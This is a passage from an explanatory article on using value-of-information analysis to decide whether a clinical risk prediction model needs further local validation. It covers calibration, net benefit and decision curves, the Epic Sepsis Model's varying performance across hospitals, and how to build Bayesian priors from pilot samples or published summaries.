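# Value of information in deciding whether a clinical risk prediction tool needs further validation before use

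## The decision to be made and how a tool's benefit is measured

Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, with more data. In recent years statisticians have applied it to clinical risk prediction tools, the formulas and algorithms that estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. A hospital or guideline panel considering such a tool can first test it on more local patients, which takes time and money, or decide on the evidence it already has. The analysis estimates the gain from this extra testing, measured in patients correctly treated, so that they can compare it with the cost of the study.

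A risk prediction tool, which statisticians usually call a model, is a fixed rule that turns a patient's characteristics into a probability of some outcome. Many are regression equations. The one Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023) use in *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* adds up weighted terms for age, pulse, blood pressure and details of a heart attack, and converts the total into the patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Others are neural networks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention one that estimates, from an electrocardiogram with a normal rhythm, whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. The type of model matters little when judging a finished one, because the calculations need only the predicted risks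 and a record of which patients had the outcome.

Developers normally do internal validation, which tests a model on patients from the population that supplied the development data, for example by holding some of them back. External validation tests the model on patients whose data were not used to build it, from another place, period or type of clinic. Ideally, they are a sample of the target population, the patients on whom doctors would use the model. For example, ADNEX estimates the probability before surgery that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients who entered their studies between 1999 and 2012. A later study, transIOTA, validated it on 894 women who joined between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

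After a validation study, a panel must decide whether to use the model and whether to collect more data about it, two decisions that are easily confused. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, argue that the panel should adopt the strategy with the best expected result on present evidence, and consider its own uncertainty when deciding whether further research is worthwhile. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, are less strict, allowing that clinicians may want more assurance before they give up a well-accepted practice.

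Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give an everyday example of the distinction in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Someone rushing home can take either of two buses, and their records of past journeys average 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other. They should take the quicker route, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Whether to time another fifty journeys is a separate question, which depends on how often they make the trip and how likely it is that the slower-looking bus is really faster.

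### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. If 100 patients each receive a predicted risk of 10% and 10 of them have the outcome, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 20 do, the model underestimates their risk. A common summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX in the 894 women, this ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

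The ratio is often reported with a calibration intercept and a calibration slope. The intercept measures overall over- or underestimation on the log-odds scale, and its target is 0. The slope describes the spread of the predictions, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. ADNEX's predictions were too low overall, but their spread was about right, with a slope of 0.93.

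Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The c-statistic measures it as the proportion of pairs, each with one patient who has the outcome and one who does not, in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. For example, a model might predict risks of 30% and 12% for two patients who have the outcome, and 20%, 8% and 5% for three who do not. These patients form six pairs, and the patient with the outcome had the higher risk in five of them (the exception is 12% against 20%), so the c-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks no better than chance and 1 for one that ranks perfectly. For yes-or-no outcomes, the c-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, so many papers report it as AUC or AUROC. ADNEX had a c-statistic of 0.91.

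Neither discrimination nor calibration shows whether using a tool would make a hospital's patients better off. The c-statistic depends only on how the tool ranks patients, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are badly wrong. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The ranking and the c-statistic stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy. A tool that gave every patient the population's average risk would be calibrated, but it could not help anyone choose whom to treat.

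*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. A reader who saw only the AUCs would not know this. Many readers are probably in that position, because *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

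Even if a model does well on both counts, there remains the question, raised in the 2008 paper by Vickers and colleagues, of how high a c-statistic is high enough. It has no answer until someone decides how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat a patient needlessly. If the treatment is safe and the disease deadly, treating everybody may be better than using an excellent model to choose whom to treat. Van Calster and colleagues likewise hold that no AUROC value marks a model as useful. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), therefore lists a measure of clinical utility among the essentials to report, along with the AUROC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks by outcome.

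Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a model may show strong discrimination or calibration after deployment and still worsen outcomes, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. For example, doctors might withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do poorly. Those patients then do poorly without it, which makes the prediction look accurate.

### The risk threshold and the exchange rate

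Measuring a tool's consequences requires specifying what doctors would do with its predictions. The usual rule is to treat patients whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold, z, and no others. Here, "treat" means any action, such as a biopsy, a referral or a prescription. Among the patients the rule selects for treatment, those who have the outcome, or would go on to have it, are true positives, and the rest are false positives.

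Clinicians must set the threshold from their judgement of the treatment, before anyone looks at how the model performs. A urologist might hold that doctors should biopsy no more than ten men to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Sometimes clinicians can calculate the threshold from the treatment's benefits and harms. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the added risk of the side effect, so the break-even point is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the break-even point would be 5%.

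Safer treatments warrant lower thresholds. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, contrast statins, where the harm of needless treatment is fairly small, with major cancer surgery. Clinicians also disagree about where to set the threshold, and discussions in several countries about ADNEX produced values from 5% to 40%. Analysts therefore tend to repeat their calculations across a range of plausible thresholds and plot the results as a "decision curve".

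The method behind these curves is the work of Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*. Their starting point is that a person's threshold already reveals how that person weighs harm against benefit, so nobody has to ask for the weights separately. The derivation is short. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the outcome, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain from treatment is

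rB − (1 − r)H.

A doctor who treats patients above z and leaves alone those below it must be indifferent at z itself. The expected gain there is zero, so zB = (1 − z)H, and therefore

H / B = z / (1 − z).

This ratio is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a 10% threshold it is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one correct treatment. It takes 49 unnecessary treatments at a 2% threshold and only four at 20%. A 50% threshold implies that a false positive does as much harm as a true positive does good, which people in medicine rarely believe.

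The derivation treats z as a true risk, and Millard and colleagues point out that setting the threshold this way assumes the predictions are calibrated. If a model predicts a risk of 10% when the true risk is 5%, doctors who follow it will treat patients they would choose not to treat if they knew the true risk. A measure of benefit should count that as a loss.

### Net benefit

Net benefit does register it, because it counts what happened to the patients whom the rule selected. It is the rate of true positives minus the rate of false positives, with the false positives multiplied by the exchange rate. Write p for the prevalence of the outcome in the target population. Write Se for the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk is at or above z, and Sp for its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whose predicted risk is below z. Three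 strategies then have these net benefits:

- Treat no one: 0
- Use the model: p × Se − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × z/(1 − z)
- Treat everyone: p − (1 − p) × z/(1 − z)

Treating no one and treating everyone are the default strategies, and one of them is often current practice. For example, urologists have routinely advised a biopsy for every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. A model that does worse than this should not be used in the clinic, however well it ranks the men by risk. The model's incremental net benefit is its net benefit minus that of the better default. If this difference is above zero, the model is the best of the three strategies.

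In an invented example, 190 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and 810 do not. At a threshold of 10%, the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Doctors who follow it will treat 171 of the 190 patients with the outcome and 324 of the 810 without it.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | False positives × 1/9 | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
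| Use the model | 171 | 324 | 36 | 135 |
| Treat everyone | 190 | 810 | 90 | 100 |

Compared with treating everyone, using the model gives up 19 correct treatments per 1,000 patients and spares 486 patients an unnecessary one. Nine unnecessary treatments count as much as one correct treatment, so sparing those 486 patients is worth 54 correct treatments. The net gain is 54 − 19 = 35 correct treatments per 1,000 patients, an incremental net benefit of 0.035. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.135 is as good as treating 135 patients in every 1,000, all of whom have the outcome, and nobody else. The gain can also be expressed as 35 × 9 = 315 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients, with no loss of correct ones.

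A test that looks plausible can lose this comparison. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, consider 100 men with raised PSA, of whom 25 have high-grade cancer. If doctors biopsy everyone, they find all 25 cancers and perform 75 unnecessary biopsies. If they biopsy only the men who test positive on a new marker, they find 22 cancers and perform 50 unnecessary biopsies. At a 10% threshold, avoiding 25 unnecessary biopsies is worth only 2.8 cancers, less than the three the marker misses, so biopsying everyone has the higher net benefit (16.7 against 16.4 per 100 men). At a 20% threshold, where four unnecessary biopsies offset one cancer found, the marker has the higher net benefit (9.5 against 6.25).

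ADNEX improves on giving every woman advanced surgery by less than its c-statistic of 0.91 might suggest. At a 10% threshold, the model classified 414 women with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one as high risk, making them candidates for advanced surgery. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.428. Operating on everyone was a fairly good policy because nearly half of the women had a malignant tumour and the threshold was low. The model improves on that policy by about 14 true positives per 1,000 women.

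Net benefit is a considerable simplification. At any given threshold it applies one exchange rate to all patients, although patients differ in how they feel about a biopsy or an operation. It assumes that doctors and patients act on the threshold, but an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. It also leaves out the burden of obtaining the prediction unless the analyst subtracts it. Vickers and colleagues (2016) explain how to do this. If a model needs a magnetic resonance scan, and doctors would accept 30 scans to find one cancer with a perfect test, the analyst subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. In the invented example above, this would remove nearly all of the model's advantage.

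### When more information is worth having

These calculations treat prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as known, but a validation study only estimates them. With a limited number of patients, the estimates may favour the wrong strategy. For example, a panel might recommend the model when treating everyone would have served patients better. Value-of-information analysis quantifies the expected loss from such mistakes, and therefore the value of avoiding them.

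Value of information analysis comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which probabilities describe what the decision maker knows and new data revise them. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* credits Raiffa and Schlaifer, who worked on decisions under uncertainty in the 1960s, with introducing it. Health economists later began using it in health technology assessment, which advises health systems on which drugs, devices and programmes to adopt. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, explain the reasoning for people who adopt treatments or fund research. Under a fixed budget, a poor choice means patients lose some health, so evidence that makes poor choices less likely has a value that analysts can calculate.

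Information has value, in this sense, only if it could change the decision. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 invented patients, the panel does not know whether the model's sensitivity at its own hospital is 90% or 80%, and considers the two equally likely. At 90%, the model's net benefit is still 135 per 1,000. At 80%, there are 152 true positives, and the net benefit is 152 − 36 = 116. Treating everyone gives 100. The model is the best strategy in both cases, so a study that established the sensitivity exactly would have no value for this decision.

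Now suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. At 60% there are 114 true positives and the net benefit is 78, which is worse than treating everyone. On present evidence the panel should still use the model, because its average net benefit, 106.5, is higher than that of treating everyone. But if a study showed that the sensitivity was 60%, the panel would switch to treating everyone and gain 22 true positives per 1,000 patients. Since the chance of this is one in two, learning the true sensitivity is worth an average of 11 true positives per 1,000 patients. This average is called the "expected value of perfect information". It is an upper limit, because a study of limited size would leave some doubt and be worth less.

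The result depends on the odds. If the chance of the lower sensitivity were one in ten, the value of learning the truth would fall from 11 per 1,000 to 2.2. A real panel has to base these odds on evidence, and often its main evidence is how the model performed on other patients elsewhere.

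## Why earlier results may not hold where the tool will be used

A published validation describes how a model performed on another hospital's patients, often several years ago. A panel's own patients may differ in ways that lower the model's net benefit, sometimes enough to make treating everyone or treating no one the better choice. Many models are never tested in new places. Researchers who have run such tests often found lower net benefit, though some models continued to perform well.

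### How performance changes

One reason is that the mix of patients may differ. A model's c-statistic can fall even if all its predicted risks are correct. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 45%, and that a model predicts both risks correctly. Its c-statistic is 0.77. In a second clinic, half the patients have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 30%, and the model's predictions are again correct. A quarter of the patients have the outcome in both clinics, but the c-statistic in the second is only 0.57 because the patients' risks are closer together. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, doctors in the first clinic can use the model to spare half their patients the treatment. In the second clinic everyone is above the threshold, so the model never changes a decision.

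A model's benefit also depends on how common the outcome is. In the earlier invented example, where 19% of patients had the outcome, the model gained 35 correct treatments per 1,000 over treating everyone. Suppose another hospital uses it at the same threshold, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 5% of patients there have the outcome. Treating no one is then the better default, and the model gains only about 3 correct treatments per 1,000 over it. If 40% have the outcome, the model does only as well as treating everyone. Below about 4.7% or above 40%, the hospital would do better without the model. In practice, the sensitivity and specificity would probably change too.

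Hospitals and researchers also define outcomes differently. Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, reviewed 48 studies of models that predict whether in vitro fertilisation (IVF) will lead to a live birth. The minimum length of pregnancy required to count as a live birth ranged from 22 to 28 weeks, so a predicted 30% chance did not refer to quite the same outcome in every study. Differences in treatment can matter as much as differences in definition. If a hospital treats patients early and prevents more cases than the hospitals that supplied the development data, the model will overestimate risk there.

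A model's accuracy can also change over time. Shahzad and colleagues describe models, built on UK registry data, that underestimated live-birth rates in later years. Recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to fit newer outcomes without rebuilding the model, corrected the underestimates.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known disappointment among clinical prediction tools. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high enough. Epic reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83.

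In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of sepsis alerts on 38,455 hospital admissions and found a c-statistic of 0.63. The alerts caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct, according to figures compiled by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

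Those figures imply that about 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with about 5% of those without one. Assessing every patient is therefore better than following the alerts if a hospital's risk threshold is below 5%, and assessing none is better if it is above 12%. The alerts improve on both strategies only for a hospital willing to assess somewhere between 8 and 18 patients to find one case.

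Epic's figures and Michigan's may differ partly because of how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotics as a predictor contributed to the model's poor performance. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little.

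Later evaluations mostly agreed with Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined results from 11 sites and found a c-statistic of 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, the c-statistic ranged from 0.54, at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis, to 0.72, at two hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* similarly reports worse performance where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so at least one result was as good as Epic's best.

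Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, they chose the cutoff score (out of 100) that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | c-statistic | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
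|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but it could still be useful in one place and harmful in another. If all four health systems were willing to assess at most five patients to find one case (a 20% threshold) and set alerts to catch 60% of cases, the model would be worth using at Emory and in Oregon. At MetroHealth, it would do about as much good as harm. At Michigan, staff would do better to ignore the alerts or raise the cut-off score, which they could not have learned from Emory's results.

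Wong and colleagues think that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients have on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Laboratory routines also mattered, because the model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. The researchers excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour without a blood count. The results may also overstate the model's performance, because the definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, which a doctor might order because of an alert. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live.

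Some of Epic's other tools matched the company's figures more closely. Patel and colleagues found a combined c-statistic of 0.79 for its deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths on the ward. Epic had reported 0.80. For its end-of-life index, they found 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89.

### Cardiovascular models against the default strategies

One company's products are weak evidence of how often models fail in general. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* describes a much larger programme, which began with a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models. The researchers found no external validation for 58% of them. They then ran 158 validations of 108 models, using data from clinical trials in acute coronary syndrome (which includes heart attacks), heart failure and the prevention of cardiovascular disease.

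The models' discrimination fell sharply in the trial data. When the trial's patients were related to the development patients in condition and setting, the median loss was 30% of the c-statistic's margin above 0.5, enough to take a model from 0.80 to 0.71. When they were only distantly related, the median loss was 55%, which would take it to about 0.64. To separate out the effect of patient mix, the researchers calculated the c-statistic each model would have had in the new data if its predictions had been correct. Relative to that benchmark, the losses were 11% and 33%, so a narrower mix of patients accounted for much of the fall. Because trial participants tend to be more alike than patients at an ordinary clinic, a hospital might see smaller losses.

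Calibration was also poor, with a typical error of half the average risk. The researchers compared each model's net benefit with that of the default strategies at three thresholds: the outcome rate in the data, half that rate and twice that rate. In 110 of 132 evaluations (83%), doctors following the model would have done worse than a default strategy at one or more of these thresholds.

The danger was greatest at thresholds far from the average risk, and the net benefit formula explains why. If the threshold equals the prevalence p, treating everyone has a net benefit of p − (1 − p) × p/(1 − p), which is zero, the same as treating no one. The model's net benefit simplifies to

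p × (Se + Sp − 1).

When the risk threshold for treatment equals the average risk, the model's net benefit is above zero if it flags a larger share of the patients who have the outcome than of those who do not, which is easy to achieve. When the threshold is half the average risk, treating everyone is already a fairly good policy. To improve on it, the model has to pick out the patients whose risk is very low, and if it underestimates some patients' risk, they miss a treatment they needed. When the threshold is twice the average risk, the model has to improve on treating no one, and overestimating risk leads to unnecessary treatment.

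Recalibration removed much of the harm. Updating the intercept, which moves all the predictions up or down together, prevented harm for every model when the decision threshold was set at the outcome rate. At the other two thresholds, the risk of harm remained substantial until the researchers updated the slope too. However, hospitals need local data on patients' outcomes to recalibrate a model, just as they do to validate one.

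Other studies have found the same combination of good ranking and poor calibration. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested the Framingham model for high blood pressure on participants in Norway's HUNT study. The model ranked people about as well as newly built models did, but it overestimated risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration, it performed nearly as well as the best new model. The model in *Predicting the risk of acute kidney injury in primary care* had a c-statistic of 0.86 in new patients, but only about half as many of them had a kidney injury within a year as it predicted.

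### Recent evidence on machine learning models

For machine learning models, much of the evidence needed to repeat that exercise is missing. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies published since 2015. Of these studies, 31.6% developed a model and validated it on separate data, and only 4.8% combined external or later-period validation with prospective data, which researchers collect as care happens. Calibration appeared in 36.2% of the studies and decision curves in 17.9%. No study measured how doctors' use of a model affected care.

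The average c-statistic in the review was 0.86, both across all the studies that reported one and among those with external or later-period validation. This does not show that external validation is unnecessary, because the averages compare different models and do not follow the same model to a new place. Ghimire and colleagues also found very few published values below 0.70, which may mean that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The values vary widely around the average, with a 95% prediction interval for a new setting of 0.68 to 0.94.

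In the IVF review, models with only internal validation had an average c-statistic of 0.814, compared with 0.756 for models tested on a later period or at another centre. The second group had only nine models, and the difference could be due to chance. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found that 15 of 45 studies included a strict independent evaluation. One model's c-statistic fell from 0.78 to 0.60, while another's stayed about the same (0.73 and 0.76).

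The evidence on discrimination is therefore mixed. There is little evidence on calibration, although poor calibration was responsible for much of the harm in the cardiovascular programme. Only 9 of the 45 sepsis studies formally analysed calibration, and only 4 of the 48 IVF studies assessed the calibration slope.

An external validation may be too small to be conclusive. *Predicting pain reduction following laparoscopic surgery for endometriosis* (Mustard, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predict whether keyhole surgery will relieve the pain of endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. The researchers built the models using a UK database from specialist centres, with more than 3,000 women for each type of pain, and then tested three of them on women from an earlier study called MEDAL.

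The model for pain during sex did reasonably well, though its c-statistic fell from 0.759 in internal validation to 0.718. The c-statistic of the model for non-cyclical pelvic pain fell from 0.741 to 0.570, barely better than chance, and the model overestimated improvement. Yet its decision curve showed a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one at thresholds up to 80%, which is hard to reconcile with such weak predictions.

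Small numbers may explain the pelvic pain model's c-statistic of 0.57 in MEDAL. Statisticians commonly recommend 100 to 200 patients with the outcome for an external validation, and MEDAL had between 56 and 88, depending on the model. If 70 women improved and 70 did not, a c-statistic of 0.57 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.66, so the model might have a modest ability to rank these women or none. The patients also differed greatly, since almost all the women in the specialist database had severe endometriosis, while MEDAL included milder cases and women without the disease. The external validation therefore doesn't settle whether a clinic should use the pelvic pain model. Mustard and colleagues call it exploratory and recommend larger and more comparable data sets.

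### What hospitals do and what the law asks of them

Many US hospitals report testing models locally. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey that about half of the hospitals answered. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their health records. Among those hospitals, 82% had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models on data from their own hospital or health system, and another 15% did not know whether they had. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models this way was 71%, up from 63% in 2023.

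These figures probably overstate how many hospitals have the evidence needed for a decision. The survey question gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, so a hospital could answer yes without having looked at calibration or net benefit. Hospitals were also not asked whether they evaluated the model before or after staff began using it. Independent hospitals were less likely to have evaluated all or most of their models (41%, compared with 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system).

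University of Minnesota researchers, who reported a 61% rate of accuracy testing in an earlier study, found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from outside developers. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons the researchers suggested for skipping a thorough evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it.

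In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises some prediction tools as medical devices. One of these, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, had a c-statistic of 0.81 in external validation, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and MedTech Dive notes that research on hospitals' use of predictive models did not show how many of those models were devices. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to evaluate the clinical performance of software that counts as a device. Both laws put the duty mainly on the manufacturer, and neither requires a hospital to validate a tool on its own patients before using it.

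### The case for going ahead without a local study

A local study can take anywhere from weeks to years. The University of Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, or about 11 a day, so it could collect 200 in less than three weeks from records it already keeps. MEDAL recruited women at 26 hospitals for nearly two years but supplied at most 88 women with the outcome for any of the endometriosis models. A study that followed new patients to test a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk would take a decade, so a hospital would have to rely on old records instead.

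While a tool is being validated, patients go without something that might have helped them. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The second version was better at all four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, so an organisation that insisted on its own validation before switching would probably have kept the worse model for longer. However, all four sites had tuned the new version, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning. A strict rule requiring local validation would also affect small independent hospitals most, because they have the least capacity to run a study and might have to do without such tools altogether.

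Another objection is that validations go out of date, as happened with the UK's IVF models. Some researchers therefore propose recurring local validation, in which each hospital checks a model on its own patients before switching it on and then at regular intervals. This makes sense for a model like Epic's, whose performance depends heavily on the hospital and whose outcome is known within days. Many hospitals already do part of this. In the 2024 survey, 79% of those using predictive models said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after introduction. But a hospital that validates locally still has to decide how many patients to include in the first check and whether to use the model in the meantime.

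The record of past validations is a good reason to ask for evidence about a model before relying on it, but it does not show how much evidence is needed. The figure of 17% free of harm applies to cardiovascular models in trial data, at thresholds the researchers chose for comparison. A panel whose model has outperformed the default strategies by a wide margin in several similar hospitals may need no further study, while one whose model has a single small validation and a narrow margin may need a large study. To find out how much evidence it needs, the panel has to express what it knows about its own model as probabilities.

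## Describing what is already known about calibration and discrimination

In the earlier two-value example, the panel thought its model's sensitivity was equally likely to be 90% or 60%. That is a crude probability distribution over the model's true sensitivity. A realistic distribution covers every plausible value of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, because net benefit depends on all three. Statisticians call this distribution current information, or the "prior", because it describes what the panel knows before the next study.

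Analysts use a computer simulation to draw one set of values from the prior, such as a prevalence of 18%, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 63%. They treat these as the true values at the panel's hospital and calculate the net benefit of each strategy. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the model is the best strategy, and by how much.

The prior describes one fixed model, so it leaves out uncertainty about how different the formula would have been if the developers had used another sample of patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, call this "model uncertainty" and recommend that validation studies report it as well.

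### Starting from a sample of local patients

The most direct evidence is a pilot sample, a small group from the target population whose predicted risks and outcomes the panel already has. In their 2025 study of the model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, Sadatsafavi and colleagues supposed that a US panel had data on 500 American patients, of whom 43 died. At a 2% threshold, the model flagged 41 of the 43 patients who died, and 147 of the 457 survivors were below the threshold.

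Counts like these convert directly into beta distributions, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. The researchers started from Beta(1, 1), where all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and added the observed counts to a and b.

| Quantity | Counts in the pilot sample | Distribution | Mean | 95% range |
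|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 43 died, 457 survived | Beta(44, 458) | 9% | 6% to 11% |
| Sensitivity | 41 deaths flagged, 2 missed | Beta(42, 3) | 93% | 85% to 99% |
| Specificity | 147 survivors below the threshold, 310 above | Beta(148, 311) | 32% | 28% to 37% |

Sensitivity has the widest range because it depends on only 43 deaths. The death rate in the pilot sample was 8.6%, higher than the 6.8% among all 23,034 US patients in the trial that supplied the data, though the prior allows for the lower figure. Hospitals often have far more data on how common an outcome is than on how well a model predicts it. If those data come from the same population and do not include the pilot patients, the analyst can add their counts to the distribution for prevalence and leave those for sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

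The Bayesian bootstrap is another way to turn a pilot sample into a prior. The analyst gives every patient a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and recalculates prevalence, sensitivity and specificity from the weighted sample. Each repetition represents one population that could have produced the pilot data. For yes-or-no outcomes with no missing data, this is equivalent to using beta distributions that start from Beta(0, 0) instead of Beta(1, 1), and the beta calculations ran more than 30 times faster. The bootstrap is worth the extra time when the data are more complicated. For example, the analyst can fill in missing values afresh in each repetition, so that the prior reflects the uncertainty from the missing data.

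The bootstrap can fail in small samples because it cannot produce an event that the sample does not contain. In the heart attack sample, 13% of patients had a predicted risk below 1%, and none of them died. Sensitivity at a 1% threshold is therefore 100% in every repetition, as if the model could never miss a death. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2023) found that the calculated value of further data at this threshold rose when the sample grew from 250 patients to 500, although more evidence should normally lower it. Starting from a flat prior avoids the problem by giving sensitivity a Beta(44, 1) distribution, which allows for values down to about 92%. In a small sample, however, the choice of prior can noticeably change the result.

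If there are no local data, an expert can supply the counts. Suppose a doctor's best guess is that 30% of patients have the outcome, and the doctor is about as sure of this as if they had seen ten patients. The prior is then Beta(3, 7), with a 95% range from about 7% to 60%. Even a range this wide may be enough to rule out a strategy, and if not, it at least shows how little the panel knows.

### Working from published summaries

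Many panels have no pilot sample, only a published validation that gives the prevalence, the c-statistic and some measure of calibration. The paper may not report sensitivity and specificity at the panel's threshold, and few papers describe the distribution of predicted risks, which would help an analyst work them out. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) shows that, given some assumptions, the usual summaries are enough to recover the missing information.

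Their method separates a patient's predicted risk, q, from the true risk, r. Here, the true risk means the share of patients with the outcome among everyone who has the same predicted risk. The calibration line connects the two:

logit(r) = a + b × logit(q),

where logit(x) is the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), a is the calibration intercept and b is the slope. An analyst who knows this line and the distribution of true risks can work out how many patients are above any threshold and how many of them have the outcome.

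An analyst can work out the distribution of true risks from the prevalence, the c-statistic and an assumed family of distributions, such as the beta or the logit-normal (a bell curve on the log-odds scale). The prevalence is the mean of the distribution, and the c-statistic depends on its spread. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau (2024), in *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic*, proved that only one member of such a family can have a given mean and c-statistic.

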